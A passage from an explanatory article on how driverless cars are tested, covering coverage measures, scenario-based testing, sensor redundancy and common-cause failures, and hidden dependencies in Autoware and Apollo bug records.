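Kuhn and colleagues warned that their approach may work less well for real-time software and other programs whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. A covering array combines parameter values, so it includes the order of events only if testers make order a parameter. For example, a test defined as "night, 44 mph, pedestrian with a bicycle" might not reproduce any of the reclassifications that mattered in Tempe. Testing every order is impractical because 20 events can occur in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders.

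Testers also have to divide continuous values such as speed and distance into bands and assume that the software behaves the same way throughout each band, which is why Kuhn and colleagues call the result "pseudoexhaustive". Narrower bands make the assumption safer but require more tests. With ten values per parameter instead of five, the number of four-way combinations rises from 3 million to 48 million, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering all 48 million takes about 20,000 tests.

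The most likely explanation for the rule that failures need few conditions is that programmers write branches with few conditions. Kuhn (2016) examined 7,685 expressions from "if" and "while" statements in avionics software and found that the number of conditions in these branches followed a similar distribution to the number of conditions behind failures in untested programs. This explanation doesn't cover learned components. A neural network combines thousands of inputs through weighted sums, so there is no obvious reason for the rule to hold. Networks might still follow it, but *TestifAI* (2026) notes that existing combinatorial methods for deep learning aim at varied inputs and coverage, and do not model how combined conditions affect behaviour.

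Coverage measures also assume that passing one test is evidence that the software can handle similar situations. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* checked this on eight openly available autopilots in merges, lane changes and intersections. The paper calls an autopilot "rational" if passing a hard test means that it also passes easier versions, for example with the other vehicles further away. All four end-to-end AI autopilots broke this rule in at least one type of scenario, where they failed unsafely in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases after passing harder ones. Among the four modular autopilots, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

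Small changes could also alter behaviour without causing a crash. The LMDrive autopilot merged successfully ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. With a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car should not have affected the decision. These are research systems, so the percentages do not apply to commercial fleets, but the results show that one passing test per band can be weak evidence about the rest of the band.

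### Counting lines of code and neurons

Other coverage measures count parts of the program instead of combinations of conditions. Suppose a car brakes if an object is in its path, the object is not a false alarm, and a braking pause has ended. Statement coverage is the share of instructions that the tests have run, so one test in which the car brakes is enough to cover the braking instruction. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the car does not brake.

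Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a stricter measure that aviation regulators expect for the most critical flight software, requires testers to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. If a decision requires three conditions to be true, four tests are enough, one with all three true and one with each condition false in turn. The other four combinations can remain untested. A similar decision with 20 conditions would need only 21 tests, out of about a million combinations.

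Kuhn, Kacker and Lei note in *Measuring and Specifying Combinatorial Coverage of Test Input Configurations* that testers may continue testing until they reach a chosen level of statement or branch coverage. But these measures apply only to code that exists. Uber's design made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so there was no code for that case that a coverage measure could show as untested. The measures also treat each decision separately, so tests could run every branch of Uber's tracker and braking logic, and score 100%, without ever combining a lost track with the braking pause.

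Code coverage is almost meaningless for neural networks because a network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single image may run nearly all of the code. In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in a tool called DeepXplore. It measures the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. In 2018, DeepGauge introduced a finer measure that divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts the sections that tests reach. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many later variants, some for single neurons and some for whole layers.

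An activated neuron does not correspond to any requirement. The same neuron may be active when the network recognises a pedestrian and when it mistakes one for a signpost. *M$^3$-Test* cites an evaluation in which neuron coverage rose without a matching rise in defects found, so it evaluates tests by the failures they expose. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes a study of two networks trained to play Mountain Car, a simple game about driving up a hill, in which high neuron coverage did not correspond to high scores. This is weak evidence about driverless cars, partly because the study compared coverage with performance rather than with faults found. The result on defects is more relevant to testing.

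### Dividing the road into scenarios

Scenario coverage and ODD coverage apply the same idea to traffic and driving conditions. Engineers first describe a situation in words, such as "a car cuts in". They turn it into a *logical scenario* by giving each parameter a range, and then into *concrete scenarios* by choosing exact values, for example a gap of 12 metres at 43 mph. To calculate coverage, they divide the ranges into bands and count how many bands, or combinations of bands, they have tested.

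The coverage score depends heavily on how engineers divide each range of values. Suppose the gap ranges from 5 to 50 metres and they split it into five bands of nine metres. One test in each band gives 100% coverage. But if the car misjudges only gaps between 11 and 12 metres, a test at a random point in the 5-to-14-metre band has an eight-in-nine chance of missing the fault. With 45 bands of one metre, the same five tests would give 11% coverage.

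*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists this arbitrariness among the reasons to doubt coverage as a rule for when to stop testing. It also mentions redundancy and bias in how testers generate scenarios.

Other road users add more combinations. If each additional vehicle has four parameters with five possible values each, it multiplies the number of complete combinations by 625. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which tests of a single autonomous vehicle missed critical behaviour that emerged when several interacted.

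#### Traffic scenes as graphs

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) states that engineers usually assess coverage for one factor at a time, or for two or three together. The paper proposes describing a scene as a graph, in which each node is a road user and each link is a relationship such as "following", "in a neighbouring lane" or "oncoming". The description works for any number of vehicles. A program then searches each scene for known patterns.

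They defined 18 patterns by hand and looked for them in 17,000 recorded scenes from six American cities and 2,050 scenes from CARLA, a widely used simulator. Overall, the patterns covered 62% of the nodes. One pattern, in which a vehicle pulls out of a lane at an intersection with other vehicles around it, appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Oncoming traffic at an intersection appeared in 9.1% of the recorded scenes and 2.6% of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in the simulator, appearing in 42.3% of its scenes compared with 31.8% of the recorded ones.

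The simulated data also had gaps within patterns. In a common scene with one vehicle ahead and another alongside, it had too few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second. A tester who checked only whether the pattern appeared would have missed this gap.

The simulated traffic was largely random, so the gaps do not reflect on any company's test programme. The method compares two sets of scenes, so it would miss a situation absent from both. Most of the analysis treats each scene as a snapshot, although Mühlenstädt and Bause describe an extension that tracks how the links change over time.

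#### When the simulator invents the scenario

Coverage is harder to measure in world models, which are learned simulators that generate traffic and sensor images in response to the car's driving. An engineer may request a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only vehicles in it. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three kinds of coverage: the conditions that testers requested, those that occurred, and those that occurred in a plausible, non-duplicate run. In a trial with two driving planners, 304 of 360 requests produced a complete run and the other 56 produced a partial one.

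They also examined 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a more conventional traffic simulator. They judged 690 to be artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a broken link in the map, and only 230 to be genuine failures of the driving system. The table shows the results of different strategies for selecting 100 events.

| Selection strategy | Coverage score | Genuine failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
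|---|---|---|---|
| Highest coverage | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov's combined score | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage alone filled more than half the budget with events that were not evidence about the car. Selecting for risk alone found genuine failures, but from a narrow range of situations. The combined score did well on both measures, partly because it was designed to penalise events with a high estimated risk of being artefacts. Its success therefore depends on those estimates. When Cui and colleagues audited 141 labels, they confirmed the distinction between artefacts and other events, but labels across all the categories agreed exactly only 41% of the time, mainly because of disputes over what counted as a duplicate.

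### Full coverage and unknown risk

Suppose engineers have a perfect simulator, agree on how to divide every range, and reach 100% coverage. Zhao and colleagues argue that they still don't know how often the car will crash, because coverage measures which situations they tested but not how often each one occurs.

Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the *probability of failure per scenario* (pfs), the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random according to how often scenarios occur in service. Like the failure rate per mile, pfs is a weighted sum over logical scenarios, but each one's weight is its share of all scenarios.

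A car that fails in 2% of cut-ins and nowhere else has a pfs of 0.6% if cut-ins make up 30% of scenarios. If they make up 0.01%, its pfs is two in a million. The coverage score could be 100% in both cases.

Even if all 1,865 tests in the four-way array passed, they would not support an upper limit on pfs, because the array deliberately gives rare and common values similar weight. Had the tests been random draws from real driving, the 3/*p* rule would support only a pfs below about one in 620, with 95% confidence. Scenario tests can yield an estimate of pfs only if testers also know how common each scenario and its variations are.

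#### Bugs that appear once in 5,000 years

Finding more faults may not make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with Edward Adams's 1980 study of large IBM systems. They report that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini give a figure of about a third, which appears to come from the same line of work, so the exact share is uncertain.

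Repairing one bug that appears every five years prevents as many failures as repairing 1,000 bugs that each appear every 5,000 years. A scenario-based programme could therefore report many more bugs than a road-test programme and still do less for safety. But these intervals are for a single system. In a fleet of 3,000 cars running continuously, each 5,000-year bug would appear about every 20 months, and 1,000 of them would cause about 600 failures a year.

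#### Random scenarios or chosen ones

Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to compare scenario-based testing with mile-based testing, in which scenarios occur as often as they do in service. In the model, the car has one fault, which causes failures with probability *q* per random scenario, and engineers repair it perfectly if a test reveals it. After *t* random scenarios, the expected probability of failure per random scenario (pfs) is *q*(1 − *q*)<sup>*t*</sup>. After *t* chosen scenarios that each reveal the fault with probability *d*, the expected pfs is *q*(1 − *d*)<sup>*t*</sup>. Scenario-based testing therefore gives a lower expected pfs only if *d* is greater than *q*.

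The answer depends on where the fault lies. Suppose there are 100 logical scenarios and a budget of 10,000 tests. A scenario-based programme runs 100 tests of each scenario, while a mile-based programme draws all 10,000 at random. The table gives two illustrative cases.

| Where the fault lies | Share of driving | Failure rate there | Chance that random tests find it | Chance that 100 tests per scenario find it |
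|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare scenario | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| A common scenario | 20% | 0.1% | 86% | 10% |

The random programme tests the rare scenario only about once, so it almost certainly misses the fault there. The scenario-based programme runs only 1% of its tests in the common scenario, which makes up a fifth of all driving. In this model, if the scenario-based tests are spread evenly over *n* logical scenarios, they are more likely than random tests to find the fault when the faulty scenario makes up less than 1/*n* of driving, and less likely when it makes up more.

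The common fault causes 200 times as many failures as the rare one. If a car had both, the risk remaining after random testing would be less than a sixth of that remaining after scenario-based testing. Once engineers have repaired the common faults, scenario-based testing works better, provided their list includes the rare scenario. Zhao and colleagues present the model only as a proof of concept, and real repairs are not always perfect.

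A simulator can also distort the estimate of pfs. Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether simulated and real tests produce similar failure rates. In their invented example, 17 of 500 road scenarios end in a near miss (3.4%), compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They calculate an 83% chance that the underlying rates are within two percentage points of each other, short of the 95% they require. When failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that also misses them could pass this check. The rates could also match even if the failures in simulation differ from those on the road.

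### What the gaps are good for

Defenders of coverage can accept these limits and still find it useful, because it shows what engineers have not tried. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some proportion of the *t*-way combinations, so engineers can measure the tests they already have without building a covering array.

Suppose engineers check the logs of 1,000 simulated drives against the 4,750 pairs and find 4,300 of them. That 91% coverage doesn't estimate safety, but the list of 450 missing pairs is useful. Some will be impossible, such as snow in a heatwave, and others will lie outside the car's ODD. The engineers can test the rest next, before running another 1,000 drives in conditions they have already tried.

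## Whether extra sensors make failures rarer or harder to find

Some companies try to reduce the testing they need by changing the vehicle's design. If two independent channels each look for every hazard, and the car brakes when either finds one, the car misses a hazard only when both channels miss it. Engineers could then test each channel separately and multiply their miss rates.

According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, developers agreed for nearly two decades that a driverless car needed several kinds of sensor to compensate for each other's weaknesses. Tesla now uses only cameras, while Waymo and Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, also use lidar and radar. Waymo and Mobileye have different reasons for this, and only Mobileye claims the extra sensors greatly reduce the testing required.

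### Mobileye's case for multiplying

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* explains that the company built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Each set of sensors, or channel, builds a complete model of the surroundings. A production vehicle carries both channels, with the cameras as the main one. Ordinary sensor fusion produces only one model, so Mobileye calls the sensors in such a system complementary rather than redundant.

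Mobileye's safety methodology states that the probability of the system missing a critical object is the product of each of its two channels' probabilities of missing it. The company says it therefore needs only tens of thousands of hours of data to validate a channel, while a fused system would need hundreds of millions of hours, which engineers would have to repeat after every software update. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) quotes its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, who compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asks how likely both are to crash at once.

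Mobileye's paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calculates the error probability for three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The car misses a danger only if at least two of them miss it. If each misses it with probability *p*, the probability that a given pair both miss it is at most *cp*<sup>2</sup>, where *c* allows for some dependence between them. There are three pairs, so the probability of a miss is at most 3*cp*<sup>2</sup>. The same bound applies to false alarms, which brings the total to 6*cp*<sup>2</sup>. If *c* is 1, each subsystem can err once in about 77,000 cases and the combined error probability will still be at most about 10<sup>−9</sup>. The paper concludes that about 10<sup>5</sup> test examples can replace 10<sup>9</sup>.

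They argue that *c* is small because different sensors have different weaknesses, but they did not measure it. For example, metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras, while bad weather affects cameras more than radar. An article carried by MacSurfer questioned this step in an earlier version of Mobileye's calculation, which multiplied 30,000 hours by 30,000 hours to get about a billion.

### What a 1% shared cause does

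Suppose two channels each fail in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures are common-cause failures, in which a single cause, such as a power fault, disables both channels. These happen once in a million hours, so the car loses both channels about 100 times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

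The next table shows how the test hours change. The last column uses the earlier 3/*p* rule, with hours in place of miles.

| Share of each channel's failures with a shared cause | Both fail, if each channel fails once in 10,000 hours | How rarely each channel must fail for both to fail once in 100 million hours | Failure-free test hours per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 100 million hours | Once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
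| 0.01% | Once in 50 million | Once in 16,000 | About 50,000 |
| 1% | Once in 1 million | Once in 1 million | 3 million |
| 10% | Once in 100,000 | Once in 10 million | 30 million |

The first row matches Mobileye's "tens of thousands" of hours. Testing the complete car for the same target would take 300 million hours, which matches Mobileye's figure for fused systems. Even if 1% of a channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, adding the second channel makes a total loss of sensing 100 times rarer. But each channel then needs 100 times more testing than the amount calculated with Mobileye's method.

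In Mobileye's formula, the 1% case corresponds to a *c* of about 100, but *c* changes as the channels improve. If engineers make each channel ten times more reliable and 1% of its failures still have a shared cause, *c* rises to about 1,000, so double failures become only ten times rarer instead of 100 times.

Engineers could try to measure the shared fraction instead of assuming it. By the 3/*p* rule, they would need to see about 300 failures of one channel, with the other working every time, to show that the fraction is below 1%. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes three million hours. Showing that the fraction is below 0.01% takes 30,000 failures and 300 million hours, which is as long as testing the whole car would take. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to redundant flight software in their 1993 paper, concluding that engineers could not feasibly verify independence at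 the reliability levels aircraft require.

Mobileye also tests its perception software on recordings from customers' driver-assistance systems, which cover billions of miles. But many of those systems rely mainly on cameras, so their recordings can reveal camera errors without showing whether a radar-lidar channel would have failed at the same moment.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known experiment on independent failure concerns software, not sensors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the theory that separately written programs fail independently, so that a majority vote among them would be extremely reliable.

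Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. All 27 passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million more random inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

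Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average failure rate from about 700 per million inputs for a single program to about 37, a 19-fold improvement. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold if their failures had been independent.

Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant later examined the faults. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that still made their programs fail on the same difficult inputs.

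Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the voting method, and his colleagues argued that the experiment's development process was not rigorous enough, and that stricter rules for specifying, testing and separating the programs would have produced fewer shared faults. In a 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson said that critics had misdescribed their work. They had claimed only that engineers should not assume without evidence that programs fail independently, not that voting was useless.

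The tenfold excess does not apply to cars, because Mobileye's channels differ more than the students' programs did. The channels receive different physical signals, while the programs received identical inputs. The experiment is still relevant because separately developed programs did not fail independently when some inputs were harder than others, and some road scenes are also harder than others.

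### Fog, glare and a rider lying in the road

The sensors have different physical weaknesses. In a talk quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that cameras work less well in darkness and glare, while lidar and radar work in both. Radar also works well in fog, rain and snow. Extra sensors can therefore help in low sun, which can blind a camera without affecting radar.

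Fog is more difficult because it affects both cameras and lidar, and it can make lidar miss real objects as well as report false ones. Mobileye's researchers acknowledged in 2017 that fog affects both sensors, but they expected cameras to miss real objects and lidar to report false ones caused by reflections from particles in the air, so the two would rarely miss the same object. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2018) tested four lidars in a fog chamber and found that fog shortened their range as well as producing false returns.

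The researchers also argued that a lidar reporting false objects would make the car slow down, which would make any remaining mistakes less dangerous. But if fog only shortens the lidar's range without producing false objects, the car needs another way to detect that it should slow down.

Two channels that share no components can still fail together more often than their overall failure rates suggest, because both may fail more in the same conditions. Suppose it is foggy for 1% of driving hours, and 90% of each channel's failures happen then. A channel that fails once in 10,000 hours overall fails in 0.9% of foggy hours. If the channels fail independently of each other in fog, both fail in about 0.008% of foggy hours, or once in 1.2 million hours of all driving. That is about 80 times the rate engineers would get by multiplying the channels' overall failure rates. They can avoid this mistake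 by multiplying the rates separately for each kind of weather, but only for conditions they have identified and measured.

Some hazards are hard for both channels for other reasons. A parked van can hide a child from cameras and lidar alike. An object may be so unusual that neither channel has learned to recognize it. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), by two of Mobileye's leaders, gives the example of a motorcycle rider who has fallen in the road and is facing traffic. A system might fail almost every time it meets this scene and still perform well on average, because the scene is rare. If both channels had this weakness, they would fail together almost every time the scene occurred, however well each performed on average.

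Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who lead Mobileye, conclude that a long average time between failures is necessary but not sufficient. They had already argued this in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), which also required eliminating unreasonable risk. Their safety case therefore does not rest entirely on multiplying failure rates, although Mobileye still promotes that method as a way to reduce testing.

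Mobileye and Waymo both operate cars with cameras, radar and lidar, so they could count how often the cameras err at the same time as the other sensors in rain, fog or glare, or around unusual objects. Neither company gives this count in its public case for extra sensors. Without it, outsiders can establish that the sensors have different weaknesses, but not whether shared failures make up 10%, 1% or 0.01% of all sensor failures.

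### Waymo's single view and Tesla's cameras

Each type of Waymo sensor has its own processing, as Carscoops (2026) reports, but Waymo's software then fuses the data into one view. Waymo does not claim that the sensors can be tested separately and their failure rates multiplied. Dolgov said that they are "not backups to each other", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He also said, in an excerpt quoted in *Waymo’s co-ceo presents on AI driving*, that redundancy need not involve different kinds of sensor, but that a company needing redundancy may as well use different kinds and benefit from their different physics.

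His main argument is that although cameras may be enough to roughly match human drivers, a camera-only system will stop improving before it is much safer than they are. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo found visibility "far better" with all three sensor types than with any removed. The comparison is relevant, but without published error rates it does not show how many crashes the extra sensors would prevent.

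Tesla's vice-president for AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said in January 2026 that cameras already capture enough information and that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", New India Abroad reported. In August 2025, after Uber's chief executive spoke in favour of combining sensors, Elon Musk had argued that doing so increases risk because disagreement between sensors makes it unclear which to trust. Teslarati quotes him as asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Musk also said that Tesla's cars became safer after the company turned off their radars.

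Musk gave no crash figures in the post to support that claim. According to Electrek (2025), Tesla's engineers reportedly tried to persuade him to keep radar. He also said that sensor disagreement was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing them on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. By February 2026, Waymo described its driverless service as covering an expanding network of freeways.

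In March 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) upgraded an investigation into Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving system, which requires a human driver to supervise it. The agency is examining whether the system fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. CBT News reports that an update from Tesla might have prevented only three of the nine. The crashes are evidence that a camera system can fail to detect when glare or fog impairs its view, but they do not establish that lidar would have prevented them or how often such failures happen per mile.

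### Which sensor to believe

Musk's question about disagreement is still an engineering problem. A channel can miss a hazard or raise a false alarm, and a rule for resolving disagreements that reduces one kind of error can increase the other. The table assumes that each channel makes each kind of error once in 10,000 hours and all errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | Missed hazard | False alarm |
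|---|---|---|
| One channel decides | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 10,000 hours |
| Either of two channels is enough | Once in 100 million | Once in 5,000 |
| Both channels must agree | Once in 5,000 | Once in 100 million |
| Two of three channels must agree | Once in 33 million | Once in 33 million |

With two channels, multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the car brakes whenever either channel detects a hazard. That rule also makes false alarms twice as common as with one channel, and sudden braking at high speed can cause a rear-end crash. Engineers may respond by making the rule less sensitive, as Uber did with its braking pause, but this removes some of the protection the second channel was meant to provide.

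Removing radar and lidar eliminates disagreements with the cameras, but it doesn't correct the cameras' mistakes. If a camera misses a pedestrian, a second kind of sensor gives the software conflicting evidence, which it may handle well or badly. Without that sensor, the software gets no such warning. Musk could still be right about a particular car if its radar raised many false alarms and its software resolved conflicts poorly. Testing that would require comparing the same system with and without radar.

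Companies use several rules to resolve conflicts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that BMW's Personal Pilot L3 normally follows a plan based on all its sensors. The system also calculates a separate safety limit from each sensor channel, and switches to a safe fallback path if the car breaks two or more of those limits. Mobileye now uses a layered rule called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, which extends majority voting to decisions with more than two possible answers.

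Any rule a company chooses adds software that neither channel contains. A bug in that software can cause it to discard a correct warning from a working sensor, so engineers also have to test the combined system, for example by injecting faults into it.

### What separate channels still share

The channels may also depend on the same hardware. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) analyses a design in which camera, radar and lidar data pass through three processors, each with its own power supply. But all three processors are in one control unit, so damage to that unit could disable them together. Another design puts two subsystems in separate control units, which removes one shared cause of failure but adds hardware and another connection to test.

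A shared clock is harder to eliminate, because sensor fusion depends on matching time stamps. Each added sensor also needs its own calibration. The driverless version of Volkswagen's ID. Buzz, which uses Mobileye's system, has 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*, so its engineers have to keep the positions and angles of 27 sensors calibrated.

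Maps can create a less obvious dependency. Mobileye's 2017 design used a map to locate objects from camera images in three dimensions. If the radar-lidar channel uses the same map to decide which lane an object is in, an outdated lane marking on the map can cause errors in both channels, even though their sensors are independent.

Training data can do the same. Mobileye and Volkswagen combine camera, lidar and radar recordings from the ID. Buzz to create "ground truth", the answers engineers use to train and check perception software. Combining sensors should make these answers more accurate. But if both channels learn from the same labels, and the labelling process leaves out fallen riders, both may learn to miss them. A test that uses those labels would mark both channels as correct.

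Engineers can reduce this risk by using different methods as well as different sensors. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), the main perception path combines several AI models by vote, while a fallback path uses simpler algorithms without AI. Mistakes in training labels cannot affect the fallback, although it may recognise fewer kinds of object. *The Safety Shell* (2023) notes that when a design adds a single simplified safety channel, the main and safety channels can have the same blind spots if engineers develop them too closely together.

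The functional-safety standard ISO 26262 also limits how much engineers can relax integrity requirements because of redundancy. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* interprets the standard as allowing a lower integrity level for a channel only if that channel can meet the original safety requirement by itself, so a radar that covers only some of the camera's weaknesses would not qualify.

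Mobileye's method of testing channels separately can show how often each one fails, but it is poorly suited to finding these shared dependencies. A wrong clock, map or label may look like an ordinary error in one channel, or like no error at all. To find shared dependencies, engineers have to run both channels on the same drives, check the results against independently made labels, and investigate every case where both were wrong.

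## What bug records and engineers report about hidden dependencies

Engineers also discover hidden dependencies when they install driving software on a vehicle. Sanghi groups these failures into four classes: timing drift, calibration shifts, competition for computing capacity, and mismatches between the vehicle's actual state and the state recorded in the driving software. In all four, each part can pass its own tests. Sanghi does not say how often these failures occur, but other engineers describe the same problems, and researchers have counted related faults in bug records.

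### Timing drift and calibration movement

A 50-millisecond difference between two sensors' clocks causes a larger position error at higher speeds. At 44 mph, it puts a lamp post about a metre out. At 67 mph (30 metres per second), the two sensors will place a stopped truck at positions 1.5 metres apart. The software doesn't crash, but its prediction and planning components work from a wrong position, so the car may brake late even though both components work correctly.

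A short test can miss clock drift because the error grows over time. Suppose a sensor's clock runs fast by 20 parts per million and the process that should correct it has stopped. The clock gains 12 milliseconds in a ten-minute bench test, but 50 milliseconds in about 42 minutes of driving. Replay and simulation can also miss the drift because their timing is fixed or more regular than a real vehicle's.

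The same problem arises with position when vibration, temperature changes or repairs shift a sensor slightly after engineers have calibrated it. If a camera turns by half a degree, the software misplaces an object 100 metres away by about 0.9 metres to one side. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres of space on each side, so this error makes its edge appear to be on the lane line, as if the car were about to change lanes.

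When a sensor has moved from its recorded position, the software's output still looks plausible, so engineers may not notice the error. On a bench, nothing shakes the sensors, and a simulator normally places them exactly at their recorded positions. A replay includes the error only if the sensor had already moved when engineers recorded the drive.

### Competition for computing capacity

Dense traffic, bursts of sensor data, logging and health checks can all need processor time and memory bandwidth at once. Bench tests may hide the resulting delays if the average processing time is acceptable. Suppose a perception program has 100 milliseconds to process each set of readings. If it takes 70 milliseconds in 99 cycles out of 100 and 170 milliseconds in the other, the average is 71 milliseconds. But at ten cycles a second, it misses its deadline about every ten seconds. Each time, a car moving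 at 30 metres per second travels three metres further than usual before the planner receives new data.

Yano and Azumi (2026) explain in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* that engineers cannot simply calculate the longest possible delay. Running times depend on the number of objects in the scene, the density of the lidar data, the state of the hardware and whatever else the computer is doing. A single worst-case limit is too pessimistic to be useful, while the longest measured time plus a margin can be too short. They conclude that engineers cannot rule out rare missed deadlines, so the vehicle needs a fallback such as an emergency stop. The fallback must get enough computing time even when the normal functions are failing.

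Autoware, an open-source driving system, illustrates why testing each program separately is not enough. In one configuration, localisation has a deadline of 20 milliseconds, while perception and control run on timers of 100 and 30 milliseconds. Even if every program meets its own deadline, the total delay from sensor to brakes can be too long. Some programs also read data from queues that do not trigger them but affect their output and running time. An engineer who checked only which program triggers which would miss those links.

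Engineers can measure many of these delays once they know to look for them. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a team that races driverless cars used trace points in its communication library to record the total delay and how much the timing of repeated tasks varied.

### When the software and the vehicle disagree

Driving software may treat a vehicle as ready even though it has reset and stopped accepting commands. At other times, the vehicle reports that all is normal while the software uses outdated information about whether the steering or brakes are available. According to Sanghi, these mismatches usually appear when the system is starting, handing over control or recovering from a fault. Tests that always begin from a clean start skip most of those moments.

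Simulation can reveal some cases where the vehicle does not do what the software commands. *Txt2Sce* (2025) generated simulated scenarios from written reports and found that a vehicle running Autoware sometimes failed to start moving on a wet road, even though the software kept issuing commands. The control software had applied high throttle and a large steering angle together, so the front wheels slipped. A simulator that did not model tyre grip would not have shown the problem.

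In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) analysed 12 incidents with driverless mining trucks from Volvo Autonomous Solutions. In one test, a truck's trailer stood tilted on a ramp with its dump body raised, and a roll-angle check correctly stopped the job. After a remote restart, the truck finished dumping its load at the same tilt. The restart had created a new roll-angle check that reported a safe angle until a short timer ran out, and the truck finished before then.

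In another incident, a truck sometimes drove onto the edge of a ramp that represented a forbidden drop. Its software searched for undrivable terrain only below a certain speed. When a small error in speed control let the truck briefly exceed its speed limit, the search switched off and the software no longer detected the edge. The person who reported the incident blamed the speed control, but the engineers fixed the problem by changing the rule for switching the search on and off.

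Both incidents appear to come from tests, so testing can find such dependencies. However, the truck in the second incident drove onto the edge in only some of the repeated runs. Seegers and colleagues chose the 12 incidents for variety, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

They also asked two Volvo engineers who knew the actual repairs to judge AI agents' explanations. One engineer accepted at least one explanation as correct in nine of the 12 cases, but the other, who was stricter, did so in four. Researchers who sort hundreds of old bugs by cause have to make similar judgements, often with less information.

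### What the bug studies counted

Researchers have mostly studied the open-source driving systems Autoware and Baidu's Apollo because their bug records are public. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) examined 499 bugs from the two projects' records up to July 2019. Two researchers independently labelled each bug's cause, symptom and location. The most common causes were faulty algorithms (139 bugs) and wrong configurations (136). Only five bugs involved misuse of an interface between the system's own components, and another six involved interference between programs running at the same time (concurrency bugs).

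Those 11 bugs are about 2% of the total, but that share may understate how common hidden dependencies are. The "algorithm" category included logic errors that developers could not fix by correcting just one of the other causes, so it may contain many interaction faults. Garcia and colleagues inferred from the small number of reports that concurrency bugs are probably rare. That inference is weak, because such bugs depend on exact timing and are hard to notice or reproduce.

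Many of the 499 bugs also had little to do with road safety. For example, 81 prevented developers from building or installing the software, and 49 were documentation errors. Only 140 directly affected driving, and 90 of those were in the planning software.

Chen, Huai and colleagues, a team that includes Garcia, got different results in a newer study, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). They examined 1,331 fixes to Apollo and Autoware up to November 2023 and labelled each fix by what it changed. One fix could have several labels. Corrections to the flow of data made up 13.6% of the labels, changes to how modules work together 6.5%, and changes to how the software tracks states 5.4%.

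These three groups add up to 25.5%. Because the older study labelled developers' mistakes and the newer one labelled repairs, this total does not show that hidden dependencies have become more common since 2020. Concurrency repairs made up only 0.3% of the newer study's labels.

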